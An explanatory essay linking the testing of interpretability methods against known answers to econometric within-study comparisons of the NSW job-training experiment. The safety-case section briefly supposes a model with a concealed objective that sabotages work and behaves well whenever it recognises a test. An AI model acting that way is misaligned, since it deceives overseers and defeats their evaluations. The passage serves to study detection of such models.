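# Testing Interpretability Methods Against Known Answers: Lessons from the Validation of Observational Estimators in Econometrics

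## What does it mean to test an interpretability method against a known answer?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the training procedure that adjusts these numbers but not the resulting values, and the finished network comes with no description of how it works. An interpretability method is a procedure that uses the network's internals to produce part of that description, such as that one part detects negation or that several components together complete a repeated phrase.

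An interpretability method's description of a model can be plausible but wrong. Nobody can look up the true mechanism to check it, and the checks that come with a method mostly measure something else, such as how closely an approximation fits. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark in which the correct account of a model's behaviour is a known decision tree. Its motivation is that, without controls, an evaluation can reward a convincing explanation that does nothing to improve predictions of what the model will do.

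Economists who estimate the effects of policies have the same kind of problem. One response is to test a method where there is a ground truth, meaning an answer fixed independently of that method. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 for the statistical methods economists then used to evaluate job training, and the programme he studied is a convenient example for explaining the terms.

### A job-training programme

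The National Supported Work programme, which ran in the United States in the 1970s, gave people with very poor job prospects up to twelve months of training in small groups, then helped them find an outside employer. The men in it were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. Measuring how much the programme raised their earnings means comparing what they earned afterwards, which is on record, with what they would have earned without the training, which can't be observed because they received it.

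Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, give each person two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, earnings in 1978 with the training, and $Y(0)$, earnings in 1978 without it. With $W = 1$ for those who took part, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = 1],$$

the average treatment effect on the treated. This is the estimand, the exact quantity that a method should estimate. It matters to be exact here. The effect of the training on the average American adult, who probably had a steady job already, is a different estimand, and a good estimate of one may be a bad estimate of the other.

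A randomized experiment estimates the trainees' missing $Y(0)$ from a randomly chosen control group. The programme's evaluation randomly assigned about half of some 6,600 people to a control group that received no training. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, schooling, motivation and everything else, so the control group's earnings can stand in for what the trainees would have earned without the training.

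Often there is no lottery, and then economists turn to an observational estimator: a statistical method that estimates the effect of a treatment from data in which chance did not decide who received it. The analyst might take the trainees' earnings and compare them with those of people in a general household survey. Simple subtraction gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid W{=}0] = \text{ATT} + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid W{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid W{=}0]\big).$$

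The bracket at the end is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had received any training. Here it would come from how different the groups already were. Men in one of the surveys LaLonde used were about 35 years old on average, while the trainees were about 25, and 87% of the surveyed men were married, compared with 17% of the trainees. In 1975, before the training, the surveyed men earned about $19,000 a year and the trainees about $3,000. An analyst who subtracted one group's average earnings after the training from the other's would mostly be measuring that earlier gap.

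Observational estimators are meant to remove the bias by comparing similar people, for instance trainees with survey members of the same age, schooling and past earnings. This works if unconfoundedness holds, meaning that among people with the same measured characteristics, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. The assumption can easily fail. Of two men with identical records, one may have signed up because he had just decided to change his life, which the data don't record.

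As Imbens and Xu stress, unconfoundedness is not directly testable, because it concerns earnings that nobody observed. An analyst can precisely estimate the adjusted difference in earnings between trainees and similar survey members, and get nearly the same figure from several estimators, even when that figure differs from the effect of the training. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

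### What interpretability methods look at, and what they claim

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers. The weights are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes while processing a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, though outsiders studying a company's model often lack that access. The numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and they have no labels.

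Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its contribution to these numbers. Within a layer, attention heads mostly carry information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. Because the contributions are summed, researchers can study them component by component, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

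The methods differ in what they do with these numbers and in whether they support a claim about where something happens, what the network represents, or why it behaves as it does.

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For an image classifier, one can calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output and draw the results as a heat map over the picture. The map is meant to show which pixels influence the output, but not how the network turns them into an answer.

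A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. A probe that predicts well supports a claim about what information is present at that point in the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences.

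Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with the one from another input, and measures how the output changes. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying one activation from the second run into the first moves the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", then the answer depends on that activation. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

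$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h$ the replacement activation, and $M$ a score such as the strength of the preference for "Paris" over "Rome". This is a claim about *where* in the network the behaviour depends, and for the change that the researcher actually made it is a causal claim. It is still narrower than people often take it to be. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that other pathways might produce the same change equally well, so a successful patch does not establish that the patched component is *the* mechanism.

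A researcher who proposes a circuit makes a more ambitious claim, that a particular subset of a network's components and connections carries out a particular behaviour. One way to find a circuit is to patch many connections and keep those with a large effect. The circuit is meant to explain *why* the network gives the answers it does, at least in the mechanical sense of what each part passes to which others.

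The usual check on a circuit is a faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the whole model's output when everything outside it is replaced. Definitions vary. A simple version, which Barez and colleagues list under the name of sufficiency, is the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x_{[\bar S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M(f(x))\big]},$$

with $\bar S$ for all the components outside the circuit. If the whole network prefers the right answer by 4 points and the circuit alone does so by 3, the score is 0.75. The replacement values might be zeros, averages or activations from a different input, and that choice can change the score. A high score shows that the circuit is enough for the behaviour on the inputs tried. It does not show that the network needs the circuit, or that the researcher has correctly described what each part of it does.

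Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different obstacle, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the list of feature strengths, $D(z)$ the activation rebuilt from them, and $\lambda$ the penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero. Someone, or another language model, then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name such as "flattery". The claim is about *what* the network represents.

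SAEs show why a method's own score cannot settle whether its answer is right. Joshi and colleagues note that if an autoencoder's features are mixed together in a reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but each feature now means something else. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures but not all of them, since different sparse dictionaries can reach similar values of the training objective.

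Joshi and colleagues propose that interpretability researchers adopt the word "estimand" for this reason. Their example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. Researchers can ask whether activations at some layer predict refusal, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, or whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it wrongly complied. These are separate estimands, and a good probe provides evidence only about the first.

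Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make a related point in economists' terms: "Validation is not identification." A quantity is identified when the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Activation patching depends on the assumption that the replacement does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and SAEs depend on the assumption that the learned dictionary matches the model's own features. These assumptions play the role that unconfoundedness plays in the training example. They can be false even when the faithfulness score is good or the reconstruction error is low.

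### Where such a claim enters a safety case

Whether an interpretability method gives correct answers matters to more than specialists, because other people may come to rely on those answers. They may do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Developers of the most advanced AI models have recently adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective (that the system is safe enough, not just that it went through a good process) and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes "mechanistic" evidence,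 which explains a model's behaviour, alongside test results and expert judgement.

A company that wants to let a language model write and run code on its servers might need a safety case arguing that the model will not sabotage its work. One supporting claim could be that the model has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that it pursues and conceals. Behavioural tests give limited support for this claim, since a model with such an aim might behave well whenever it recognises a test. The company could therefore add evidence from interpretability, reporting that it looked for hidden objectives inside the model and found none.

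How informative that line is depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden objective if there was one. Suppose, for illustration, that the company starts with a 10% suspicion that there is one and that its method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 90% of hidden objectives, a clean search lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If it catches half of them, the suspicion falls to about 5%. If it catches none, the suspicion stays at 10%, although the company's report would read the same in all three cases.

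Barez and colleagues describe two ways a search that finds nothing can mislead. A team might examine 30% of a model's computations and find no "deception circuit" because the circuit is in the other 70%. Or the team might search an SAE's approximation of the model, which can lack a mechanism that the model itself contains. Searching the same model further doesn't show how often the method detects hidden objectives. Measuring that rate requires running the method on models already known to contain them.

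### The parallel

In the comparison with job training, the interpretability method corresponds to the observational estimator, and the network's actual mechanism corresponds to the programme's actual effect. The experiment corresponds to a network whose workings someone fixed beforehand, for example by having a computer program write its weights or by training a particular behaviour into it. Researchers apply the method without giving it the answer and count how often it is right.

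The parallel with econometrics needs testing too, and there are reasons to doubt it. One is that interpretability researchers can run experiments that economists can't. They can rerun a network as often as they like and change any activation in it, whereas an economist can't rerun 1978 to see how a man would have fared without the training. Researchers can therefore directly answer some questions about cause and effect inside a network that economists could only estimate in their own field.

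Testing on a network built to have a known mechanism is worse than the job-training test in another respect. The job-training experiment measured the same trainees whose gains the observational estimators had to reproduce. The built network is usually not the one a company wants to deploy, and a method that does well on it could do badly on the company's network.

The answers also differ in form. An experiment yields a sum of money with a margin of error, so an estimate's distance from it can be measured in dollars. A mechanism is a description, and two researchers could describe the same computation at different levels of detail without either being wrong. Barez and colleagues list whether such explanations have an objective ground truth at all as one of the field's open questions.

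## What did economists learn by checking observational estimates against experiments?

Economists learned that commonly used estimators could misestimate the effect of a training programme by thousands of dollars, and that the checks available without an experiment did not reliably reveal the error. Newer methods later came close to the experimental result on one version of the same data, but economists still disagree about how much that proves.

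This kind of test, now called a within-study comparison, sets an observational estimate beside the estimate from a randomized experiment on the same treated group. Both estimates use the same trainees and differ only in the comparison group. *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* (Calónico and Smith, 2015) traces this literature to LaLonde, though it notes that Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard did something similar with the same experiment at about the same time.

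### Removing the control group

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) began with the 6,616 people in the National Supported Work experiment. LaLonde needed their earnings both before and after the training, which ruled out most of the sample. The programme's evaluators had scheduled the later interviews for only a random subset of participants and failed to reach some of those. LaLonde also left out men who had entered before 1976 or were still in the programme in January 1978. This left 297 trained men and 425 male controls, and 600 trained women and 585 female controls. The women were all long-term recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash welfare programme.

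The experimental estimate is the difference in average earnings between the trained group and the controls. Trained men earned $5,976 in 1978 and the controls $5,090, so the training raised their earnings by $886 a year. For the women, whose earnings LaLonde measured in 1979, the figures are $4,670 and $3,819, a gain of $851. All of LaLonde's amounts are in 1982 dollars. These benchmarks are also uncertain. The standard error for the men is $476, so a 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about $1,800. An observational estimate that misses $886 by a few hundred dollars has therefore not clearly failed.

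LaLonde then set the controls aside and drew comparison groups from two surveys, as an economist without an experiment might. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) supplied 2,493 male heads of household under 55, and the Current Population Survey, matched to Social Security earnings records (CPS-SSA), supplied 15,992 men. Most of these men were much better off than the trainees, so he also selected smaller groups that resembled the trainees more closely. PSID-2 and CPS-SSA-2 contain only men who were out of work when surveyed in the spring of 1976. PSID-3 and CPS-SSA-3 narrow these groups further, and CPS-SSA-3 keeps only men whose 1975 income was below the poverty line.

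With each group he ran the estimators that economists then used to evaluate federal training programmes. Most were linear regressions of the form

$$Y = \alpha + \delta W + \beta^{\top} X + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is earnings after the training, $W$ marks the trainees, $X$ lists the characteristics to adjust for, and $\delta$ is the estimated effect. A different approach, called difference in differences, compares how much the two groups' earnings grew between 1975 and 1978. It removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over time. The table gives a selection of LaLonde's estimates for men.

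| Comparison group | Number of men | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling, race | Difference in growth since 1975 | Adjusted for all measured variables, including 1975 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | 425 | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID-1 | 2,493 | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID-2 | 253 | −$4,020 | −$3,482 | $484 | −$792 |
| PSID-3 | 128 | $697 | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
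| CPS-SSA-1 | 15,992 | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS-SSA-2 | 1,283 | −$4,095 | −$1,675 | $226 | −$319 |
| CPS-SSA-3 | 305 | −$1,300 | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

The choice of estimator hardly affects the result with the real controls, but with the survey groups the result depends heavily on both the estimator and the group. Adjusting for age, schooling and race with PSID-1 gives an estimated effect on 1978 earnings of −$8,067, with a standard error of about $1,000. If this were right, the trained men would have earned about $14,000 that year without the programme, yet the real controls earned only $5,090. A government using this estimate to decide whether to continue the programme, which cost about $6,800 per man, would have been badly misled.

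LaLonde thought few economists would have reported the difference-in-differences estimates in the growth column, even though they look much better. He gave two reasons. First, the trainees were about ten years younger than the PSID-1 men, and young men's earnings rise faster with or without training. Adjusting for age changes the $425 estimate to −$749. Second, the trainees had applied after a period of unusually low earnings, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip, and their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without training. A comparison group's earnings can recover too. LaLonde had picked the CPS-SSA-3 men for being poor and out of work, and their earnings then rose by $4,548 in three years with no training, which is presumably why the growth estimate for that group is −$1,637.

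LaLonde also tried James Heckman's two-step method, which first models who joins the programme and then uses that model to correct the earnings equation for unmeasured differences. For men, its estimates ranged from −$1,333 to $213, mostly closer to the benchmark than those from ordinary regression but still too low. This may be partly due to how LaLonde applied the method. Calónico and Smith point out that the participation step needs reweighting when trainees make up a far larger share of the data than of the population, and LaLonde did not reweight it. They also point out that one of the variables he used to identify the model, living in a metropolitan area, was a perfect one-way predictor of who was a trainee.

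Observational estimates tended to be too low for men and too high for women, so an economist could not have corrected the estimates for one group by subtracting the bias measured in the other.

### A wrong estimate that passed the check

Bad estimates are less alarming if economists can tell which ones are bad, so LaLonde examined which estimates would have passed the checks a careful economist would run.

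The main check was to apply the estimator to earnings in 1975, before anyone in his sample had been trained. The true effect of the training on those earnings is zero, so an estimate far from zero means that the adjustment has failed to make the groups comparable. Economists now call this a placebo test: running a method where the true answer is zero or nothing, to see whether it still reports a finding. (Interpretability researchers have borrowed the idea for neural networks.)

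The check worked on the men's data, at least in the worst cases. For PSID-1, adjusting for age, schooling and race leaves a gap of −$7,624 in 1975 earnings, before the training. That is nearly as large as −$8,067, the estimated effect of the training from the same regression. A researcher who had seen the earlier gap would have had good reason to reject that estimate.

The PSID-2 comparison group for women consists of 173 heads of household who received AFDC in 1975. Using this group and adjusting for age, schooling and race gives a training effect of $870, which is $19 from the experimental benchmark. But the same regression shows a gap of −$1,515 in 1975 earnings, before the training began, so a careful economist would have rejected the estimate, even though it was close to the benchmark, apparently by accident.

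PSID-3 for women keeps the 118 women in PSID-2 who were not working when surveyed in 1976. They averaged 10.3 years of schooling, the same as the women in the experiment, and 85% of them were black, compared with 84% of the trainees. They were older, with an average age of 41 compared with 33. PSID-3 passes the check on 1975 earnings, because the adjusted gap is −$100 with a standard error of $208, which is no evidence of a difference. The same check gives −$22 for the real control group.

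With PSID-3, the estimated effect of the training is $2,915, more than three times the true effect. Changing the estimator doesn't reveal the problem either. LaLonde's seven estimates with this group, from plain subtraction to a regression with all the measured variables, range from $2,915 to $3,145. With the experimental controls, the estimates range from $833 to $883. Both sets are stable and pass their placebo tests, and as LaLonde remarked, a researcher who didn't know which set came from the experiment could not choose between them.

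The yearly averages show where the comparison broke down.

| Average earnings of women | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $895 | $1,794 | $6,143 | $4,526 | $4,670 |
| Experimental controls | $877 | $646 | $1,518 | $2,885 | $3,819 |
| PSID-3 | $937 | $665 | $891 | $1,631 | $1,602 |

The trainees' earnings in the middle years include wages from the programme, and the averages for those years come from fewer women. The controls and the PSID-3 women had almost the same average earnings as each other in both 1975 and 1976. After that, the controls' earnings rose by more than $3,000, while the PSID-3 women's rose by less than $1,000. An economist who compared the trainees with the PSID-3 women would have credited the training with a recovery that most of the controls made without it.

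It is harder to say why the controls recovered and the PSID-3 women did not. Everyone in the experiment had applied for a work programme, and women who apply probably want a job more, or are better placed to take one, than welfare recipients in general. Calónico and Smith leave PSID-3 out of their analysis because it selects women for having no job at their 1976 interview, which took place after random assignment of the women in the experiment began in January 1976. This is a sound objection to the design, but it can't easily explain the whole error, since the controls' average earnings in 1976 were just as low.

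In interpretability, the corresponding case would be an account of a circuit that is wrong but keeps a high faithfulness score even when the researcher changes the replacement values. LaLonde's example doesn't show how often this happens, but he could discover his own error only because he had the experimental controls.

### Better tests or better estimators?

LaLonde concluded that policymakers should expect large and unknown biases in the existing evaluations of training programmes. The natural remedy was to run more experiments, and he reported a tentative decision to use random assignment in part of the next federal training programme.

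Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing among alternative nonexperimental methods for estimating the impact of social programs*, thought this too pessimistic. They expected estimators that make different assumptions to give different answers, and argued that the pessimists had not systematically discussed how to choose among them. They returned to the National Supported Work data and reported that a simple testing procedure eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment.

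LaLonde had acknowledged that an economist using the tests might have chosen correctly with more years of earnings from before the training. His public data had only one calendar year. But after eliminating bad estimators, an economist still has to choose among those that remain. According to Imbens and Xu's review, economists made little use of the approach, and when several estimators with different assumptions all fitted the data acceptably, it didn't clearly show which one to prefer. For the PSID-3 women, for example, the tests fail to eliminate the wrong answer.

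The other response was to build a better estimator. Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, suspected that much of the error in LaLonde's estimates came from comparing trainees with men who were very different from them. A linear regression on the CPS data fits a line mostly to thousands of men with steady jobs, then extends it to a few hundred men without them. If the relation between age, schooling and earnings is different among the very poor, the extended line will be wrong for them. Adding more men with steady jobs would make the line more precise, but it wouldn't fit the trainees any better.

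They used the propensity score, which is the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the treated group:

$$e(x) = \Pr(W = 1 \mid X = x).$$

A single man of 25 with no diploma and no recent earnings might have a score of 0.6, while a married man of 45 with a good salary might have a score very near zero. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin had proved in 1983 that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of all the characteristics in $X$. It is usually impossible to find a survey member who matches a trainee on ten characteristics at once, but because of this result the economist can match on the score alone.

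The procedure has four steps. The economist estimates the scores with a statistical model of who is a trainee, checks that trainees and survey members with similar scores really do have similar characteristics, and revises the model if they don't. Then each trainee $i$ gets as his match $m(i)$ the survey member with the closest score, and the estimate is the average difference in earnings,

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{i:\, W_i = 1} \big( Y_i - Y_{m(i)} \big),$$

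with $n_1$ the number of trainees. Survey members whom no trainee resembles drop out. Nothing in the choice of the score model requires looking at earnings after the training, so in principle the economist can't steer the answer.

Dehejia and Wahba also changed the sample. Earlier research had found that one year of past earnings is a poor guide to a trainee's prospects, so they kept only the men whose earnings they could establish for both 1974 and 1975. These men had either joined early enough for the interviews to cover 1974 or joined later after being out of work. That left 185 trainees and 260 controls. Because the selection used only facts from before the training, random assignment still held within the subsample, and subtracting the controls' average earnings from the trainees' still gave a valid benchmark. But the benchmark now applied to a different group of men, for whom the effect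 of the training was $1,794, about twice the original $886.

Matching did very well on this subsample. The simple difference in average earnings is −$8,497 with the CPS men and −$15,204 with the PSID men, by Imbens and Xu's calculation. *Practical propensity score matching* (Dehejia, 2005) reports matching estimates of $1,589 and $1,869, respectively. The change of sample alone does not explain the improvement. When Dehejia and Wahba ran regressions like LaLonde's on the same men, adding 1974 earnings, their best specifications still missed the benchmark by about $1,000 for most comparison groups.

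### How fragile was the success?

Many readers took the result to mean that matching had answered LaLonde's critique. Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, applied the same methods to LaLonde's full male sample and to a still smaller subsample. They found that the estimates were highly sensitive to the variables in the score model and to which men were included. They concluded that matching was a useful tool but not "a general solution to the evaluation problem".

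The subsample's definition drew particular attention. As Calónico and Smith describe, Dehejia and Wahba kept men with earnings in the earlier year only if they had entered the experiment between January and April 1976, but kept men without such earnings regardless of when they entered. They had a reasonable motive, since a man with no earnings in one period had probably had none a few months earlier. But the rule also produced a group with an unusually large share of long-term unemployed men, so the success might not hold for other groups.

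Dehejia replied that Smith and Todd had misused the method. They had applied score models built for one sample to others, where the models left trainees and survey members visibly different in schooling, race or marital status. When he built a separate model for each sample and each survey, his estimates were close to the benchmark every time. He also deliberately applied each model to the other samples to see how far the estimates moved, which helps show how reliable his result is.

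| Sample of men | Benchmark | CPS, own model | CPS, borrowed models | PSID, own model | PSID, borrowed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde (297 trainees) | $886 | $880 | −$1,419, −$473 | $863 | −$37, $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba (185) | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,283, $1,867 | $1,869 | $1,313, $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd (108) | $2,717 | $2,705 | −$77, $184 | $2,711 | $417, $1,494 |

In the middle row the estimates stay in the right region whichever model produces them, but in the other two rows they fall far outside it under some models. Dehejia concluded that no estimator works everywhere, and that the best to hope for is one that "raises a red flag if it is not functioning well". A careful economist without the experimental results would have noticed the instability and declined to report an estimate for LaLonde's sample or for Smith and Todd's, while accepting the one for Dehejia and Wahba's.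 On this view matching passed the test, because the instability of its estimates also showed where not to use it.

This is a better defence than a table of close matches. The matches in the top and bottom rows are suspiciously good, with four estimates within $25 of their benchmarks despite standard errors between $817 and $1,474. Even an unbiased estimator would usually miss by hundreds of dollars on samples this small. Dehejia chose his models by whether they balanced the characteristics, not by their estimates, so the closeness may just be luck, but it isn't evidence of accuracy.

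The weak point in Dehejia's defence is that stability is informative only if wrong answers tend to be unstable. The table shows that they sometimes are, but the seven estimates for the PSID-3 women lay within $230 of one another and were all too high by about $2,100 or more.

Part of LaLonde's original comparison could not be reproduced exactly. The data on the women had been lost, so two decades of argument concerned only the men. Calónico and Smith rebuilt the women's data from the raw surveys. They reproduced LaLonde's experimental samples almost exactly, but got 679 women for PSID-1 where he had 595, for reasons they could not establish. Some of the old estimators perform much better on the rebuilt data. A regression that adjusts for age, schooling, race and 1975 earnings misses the experimental estimate by less than $200 with either PSID-1 or PSID-2, whereas LaLonde's figures imply errors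 of roughly $500 and $700. This surprised Calónico and Smith, because average earnings in their survey groups are not very different from those in LaLonde's. If a modest change in the survey groups, perhaps in who counts as a retired household head, can alter the errors this much, then one within-study comparison is a weak basis for ranking estimators.

### When the estimators agree with one another

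Forty years after LaLonde's study, economists have many more estimators, and Imbens and Xu ran ten of them on the men's data. Their reanalysis separates two ways an observational estimate can go wrong, which LaLonde's regressions had mixed together.

What any of these estimators can calculate from the data is the adjusted difference

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid W = 0, X] \,\big|\, W = 1 \big\},$$

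that is, the trainees' average earnings minus the average earnings of survey members with the same characteristics. To calculate it, the economist needs overlap, the condition that every kind of treated unit has comparable untreated units in the data. Formally, $\Pr(W = 1 \mid X) < 1$ for every trainee's characteristics. If some trainees have no counterpart in the survey, the inner average doesn't exist for them and the estimator has to invent one by extrapolation.

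The adjusted difference equals the effect of the training only if unconfoundedness, $W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y(0) \mid X$, also holds. That is, among men with the same characteristics, being a trainee must be unrelated to what they would have earned without the training. An economist can check overlap in the data and often improve it, but cannot make unconfoundedness true by choosing a different estimator.

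Imbens and Xu first checked overlap in the Dehejia–Wahba data and found it very poor. Many trainees had propensity scores higher than those of any survey member, and large parts of the surveys had scores close to zero. They therefore trimmed the samples by estimating each man's probability of being in the experiment and discarding men beyond preset thresholds. They then paired each remaining trainee with one survey member, which left 164 pairs with the CPS and 80 with the PSID. Discarding some 99% of the CPS men reduced precision only a little, because precision was limited mainly by the number of trainees.

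Trimming also changes the estimand because it removes some of the trainees. Imbens and Xu therefore used the experiment to recalculate the benchmark for men like those who remained. The benchmark rose slightly from $1,794 to $1,911 for the CPS sample. For the PSID sample it fell to $306, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original $1,794 is thus the wrong benchmark for estimates from the trimmed samples.

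Before trimming, the estimates with the PSID ranged from $4 to $2,420, depending on the estimator. After trimming, they were much closer together, as were the estimates with the CPS. Once trainees and survey members have similar recorded characteristics, it matters much less whether the economist uses regression, matching, weighting or a machine-learning method that combines them.

Similar results from different estimators show only that the methods produce the same adjusted difference. With the trimmed CPS sample, the estimates were all close to the benchmark of $1,911. With the trimmed PSID sample, they were similar to each other but negative, while the benchmark was positive. The PSID result is not conclusive, because with 80 pairs the standard errors are large enough to cover the gap. On LaLonde's original male sample, where 1974 earnings are missing, the estimates again fell within fairly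 narrow ranges, but these were mostly below zero and missed the benchmark of $886.

Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test with 1975 earnings as the outcome, which the training could not yet have affected, so the true effect was zero. They removed 1975 earnings and employment from the list of characteristics and adjusted for the rest, including 1974 earnings. With the experimental controls, the estimated effect was close to zero. With the survey groups, all the estimators found large negative effects. Trimming made the estimates more stable but did not bring them to zero. Survey members who matched the trainees on everything up to 1974 were already earning a good deal more than them in 1975.

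How bad this is for the main estimates depends on why the placebo test failed. The main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, so it may be fine if those earnings carry the missing information. It isn't fine if the groups differ in something nobody recorded, such as perseverance. The placebo test can't distinguish between these explanations, but failing it removes a reason to trust the estimate. In the CPS sample, the estimated average effect was still correct. As with the PSID-2 women, though, an economist without the experiment would have had no good grounds for believing it.

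Some evidence suggests that the CPS estimate was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of the training separately for men with each trainee's characteristics. These effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS data. The CPS estimates were negative for over a quarter of the trainees, although their average was close to the benchmark. An official could have relied on that average to decide whether to fund the programme, but using the separate estimates to decide whom to admit would have excluded many men whom the training probably helped. After trimming, the two sets of estimates roughly agreed, though the CPS estimates still ranged more widely, from −$2,877 to $5,758, compared with −$218 to $4,324 in the experimental data. Some disagreement was to be expected because the experimental estimates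 for particular kinds of men are themselves noisy.

The results for women were similarly mixed. With the PSID as the comparison group, many modern estimators came close to the experimental benchmark, though with large standard errors. However, a placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975 failed, and the estimated effects for subgroups of women were wrong.

Placebo tests gave better results when Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that measured how prize size affected later earnings. Winners of larger and smaller prizes differed somewhat at the outset, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more likely to answer the survey. But the data included six years of earnings from before the win, and the placebo tests strongly supported unconfoundedness. The results likely differed from those for the job-training data because prizes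 were assigned largely by chance and the long earnings record accounted for most of the remaining differences between winners.

Dehejia and Wahba's trainees combined with the CPS men became a standard benchmark in causal inference, and most methodological studies that use the LaLonde data test their estimators on that combination. Imbens and Xu found it to be an outlier. Other combinations of trainees from the same programme and survey members are harder, and estimators that do well on this one often fail on them. They warn that its popularity may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence" that modern estimators recover causal effects even where unconfoundedness probably doesn't hold.

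## What makes such a comparison a fair test of a method?

A within-study comparison is a fair test of an observational estimator when its two untreated groups differ only in that one was formed by random assignment and the other was not. LaLonde's comparison groups differed in several other ways, as did those in most of the job-training studies that followed. As researchers removed these extra differences, observational estimates matched experimental ones more often. They still did not always match, and a very large test on advertising shows that estimators can fail badly even without these differences.

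### Place, time and measurement

Both estimates use the same trainees, so the trainees drop out when one is subtracted from the other. Write $\bar Y_T$ for the trainees' average earnings, $\bar Y_R$ for the randomized controls' and $\bar Y_S$ for the adjusted average of the survey members. Then

$$(\bar Y_T - \bar Y_S) - (\bar Y_T - \bar Y_R) = \bar Y_R - \bar Y_S.$$

The estimator's error is the gap between two groups of untrained people, so some later researchers left the trainees out. Anything that makes the two groups' recorded earnings differ adds to this gap. LaLonde's controls lived where the programme operated and reported their earnings to its interviewers. The survey members lived all over the country, and their earnings came from a different questionnaire or from government records. If wages had risen faster in the programme's cities than elsewhere, an estimator would have missed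 the benchmark even if it corrected perfectly for who chose to apply.

A national evaluation of welfare-to-work programmes shows how much location can matter. The evaluation included experiments at several sites, so researchers could use one office's control group as the comparison group for another's. When both offices were in the same city, the two groups' earnings did not reliably differ in Oklahoma City, Detroit or Riverside, even without adjustment, but they did in Portland, the smallest site. When the offices were in different states, or in different cities in the same state, earnings differed clearly, and none of the ten kinds of adjustment tried, including regression and propensity scores, removed the gap.

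All of these people were welfare recipients in mandatory programmes, so the failures across cities and states can't come from comparing people who chose to apply with people who didn't. Differences between places were enough on their own to make the estimators fail. The success within cities is also less encouraging than it looks, because comparing two nearby welfare offices in a mandatory programme doesn't test whether an estimator can correct for the decision to apply, as LaLonde's estimators had to.

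### Seven criteria

By 2008 methodologists had drawn up seven criteria for a good within-study comparison. Each one prevents a particular mistake.

1. There are at least two untreated groups, one formed by chance and one not. Without the randomized group there is no ground truth, and two observational estimates can agree because they share an error.
2. The experiment and the observational study have the same estimand. Otherwise two correct answers can look like a disagreement. In a lottery that let Tongans emigrate to New Zealand, winning raised income by NZ$91 a week on average, while actually moving raised it by NZ$274, because many winners stayed at home.
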